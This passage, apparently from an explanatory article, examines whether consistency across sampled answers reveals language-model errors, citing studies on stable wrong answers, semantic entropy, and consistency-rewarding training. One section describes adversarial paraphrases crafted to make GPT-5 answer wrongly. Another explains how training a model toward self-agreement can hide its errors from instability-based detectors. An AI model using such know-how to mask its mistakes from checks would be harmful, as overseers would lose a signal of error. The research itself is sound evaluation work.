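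Flouro and Chadwick also treat error as the sum of squared bias and variance, so that lower variance means less error if the bias stays the same. That formula applies to squared errors in numerical predictions, not to answers that are simply right or wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, making it always give the more common answer lowers its accuracy from 40 per cent to zero. Flouro and Chadwick warn against optimising stability alone and recommend always reporting accuracy with it, but their results tables give no accuracy. Their company, SparseTech, is developing the compression method and has a patent pending.

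### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles was true. They repeated the same prompt ten times per hypothesis and scored the answers against the articles' findings. The paper gives enough detail to calculate how many errors were stable.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
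|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

In 2025, the model gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8 per cent of hypotheses. That answer was wrong for 13.9 per cent of all hypotheses, and these hypotheses produced about 70 per cent of all wrong answers. Accepting only unanimous answers would have raised accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. When its answers were mixed, the model was right 54 per cent of the time.

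Most of these stable errors probably come from the model's tendency to answer "true". It identified only 16.4 per cent of the hypotheses that the articles had not supported. Because its overall accuracy was 80 per cent, at most 24 per cent of the hypotheses can have been unsupported, so a program that always answered "true" would have been right at least 76 per cent of the time, with perfect consistency. Cicek and colleagues put the chance-adjusted accuracy at 60 per cent, but that figure uses a coin toss as the baseline. They also caution that a hypothesis unsupported in one study may still be true.

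### What flagging unstable answers achieves

Imagine 100 answers, divided as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70 | 10 |
| Unstable | 8 | 12 |

Flagging the 20 unstable answers catches 12 of the 22 errors. Of the 80 remaining answers, 70 are correct, so accuracy rises from 78 to 87.5 per cent. As a yes-or-no detector, the flag has an AUROC of 0.72. A better test that did not flag the eight unstable but correct answers would leave 88 answers, but their accuracy would be only 88.6 per cent because the ten stable errors would remain.

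*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives comparable figures for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Depending on the model, 5.5 to 10 per cent of tasks were consistent and wrong, and 6 to 19 per cent were inconsistent and wrong. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, but only 54 to 62 per cent of tasks then received an answer. For Claude, 61 per cent of errors were consistent. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by at most two points, because an agent could make the same early mistake in run after run.

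How much a stable answer can be trusted also depends on how often the model is right overall. In Joo, Min and colleagues' *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), an older OpenAI model answered questions twice, the second time starting from a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Between 83 and 90 per cent of correct answers stayed the same, but so did 33 to 48 per cent of wrong ones. On HotpotQA, 34.5 per cent of all the original answers were correct, compared with 57 per cent of those that stayed the same after "It must be". On NQ-open, the figures were 54 and 72 per cent.

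Unstable correct answers occur in current models too. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. They tested these on questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 10 per cent of the questions wrong when given one paraphrase of each, and 26 per cent wrong at least once when given five. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 6 and 15 per cent. A detector that flagged any change in the answer across five such paraphrases would have rejected at least a quarter of GPT-5's correct answers on SimpleQuestions. Ordinary paraphrases should cause fewer errors, since these were written to cause them.

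### Questions with many good answers

Variation can also be harmless. A model asked for a novel set in Paris might name ten different books in ten runs, all of them suitable. The semantic entropy would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for ten samples and the same score the model would get if it had invented ten different titles.

Even a question with one answer can produce legitimate variation. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so Farquhar and colleagues' method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

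Biographies are harder, because a sentence may describe a person's family in one version and their profession in the next. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Variation among these answers again suggests an error, but the method relies on questions with a single right answer, so it doesn't extend to requests for a poem or a business idea.

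Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. According to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part of the uncertainty about meaning, as a single model represents it. Estimating the epistemic part requires considering other models that the same training data could have produced, which is very difficult when models have billions of parameters.

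The distinction explains both failures of semantic entropy. If several models each name many Paris novels, their answers vary because the question has many correct answers. If each model confidently gives a different year for a battle, each has a semantic entropy of zero, although at most one can be right. Only comparing the models reveals the uncertainty, which is why a second model helped Tan and colleagues.

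### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could try to remove instability by rewarding a model for consistent answers. If this training stabilised all 20 unstable answers in the example above without changing which were correct, accuracy would still be 78 per cent. But all 22 errors would now be stable, so a test for instability would detect none of them. The accuracy of the answers that pass the test would fall from 87.5 to 78 per cent.

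Ordinary training may already have some of this effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that models trained only to predict text will usually be calibrated at the level of meaning. For example, answers that appear in 70 per cent of samples would be right about 70 per cent of the time, and answers that appear in every sample would nearly always be right. The prediction doesn't extend to models that have also had reinforcement learning, which can break this calibration.

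Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The share of TruthfulQA questions on which all ten sampled answers fell into one group rose from 1.0 to 28.5 per cent. In another series of models, the share rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after training on example answers, and to 4.0 per cent after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A third series reached only 0.5 per cent, so the effect depends on the training recipe. The paper grouped answers by shared pairs of words, so part of the rise may reflect more uniform phrasing. Where all the answers fell into one group, methods based on sampling had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the entropy of the next-token distributions reached 0.60.

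Some training methods reward consistency. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) uses low semantic entropy as the training objective. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward low entropy without using any correct answers and report better results on several mathematics and science benchmarks.

Such gains are possible when a model's most common answer is usually right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, its accuracy on that question would rise to 100 per cent. If it started at 40 per cent, its accuracy would fall to zero. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while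 the variation that could have exposed the remaining errors disappears.

Accuracy doesn't always rise with agreement. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with the majority answer as the target. Agreement among its samples grew much faster than when the targets were the correct answers, but without a matching gain in accuracy. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model received rewards for agreeing with itself on 64 multiple-choice questions and mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.
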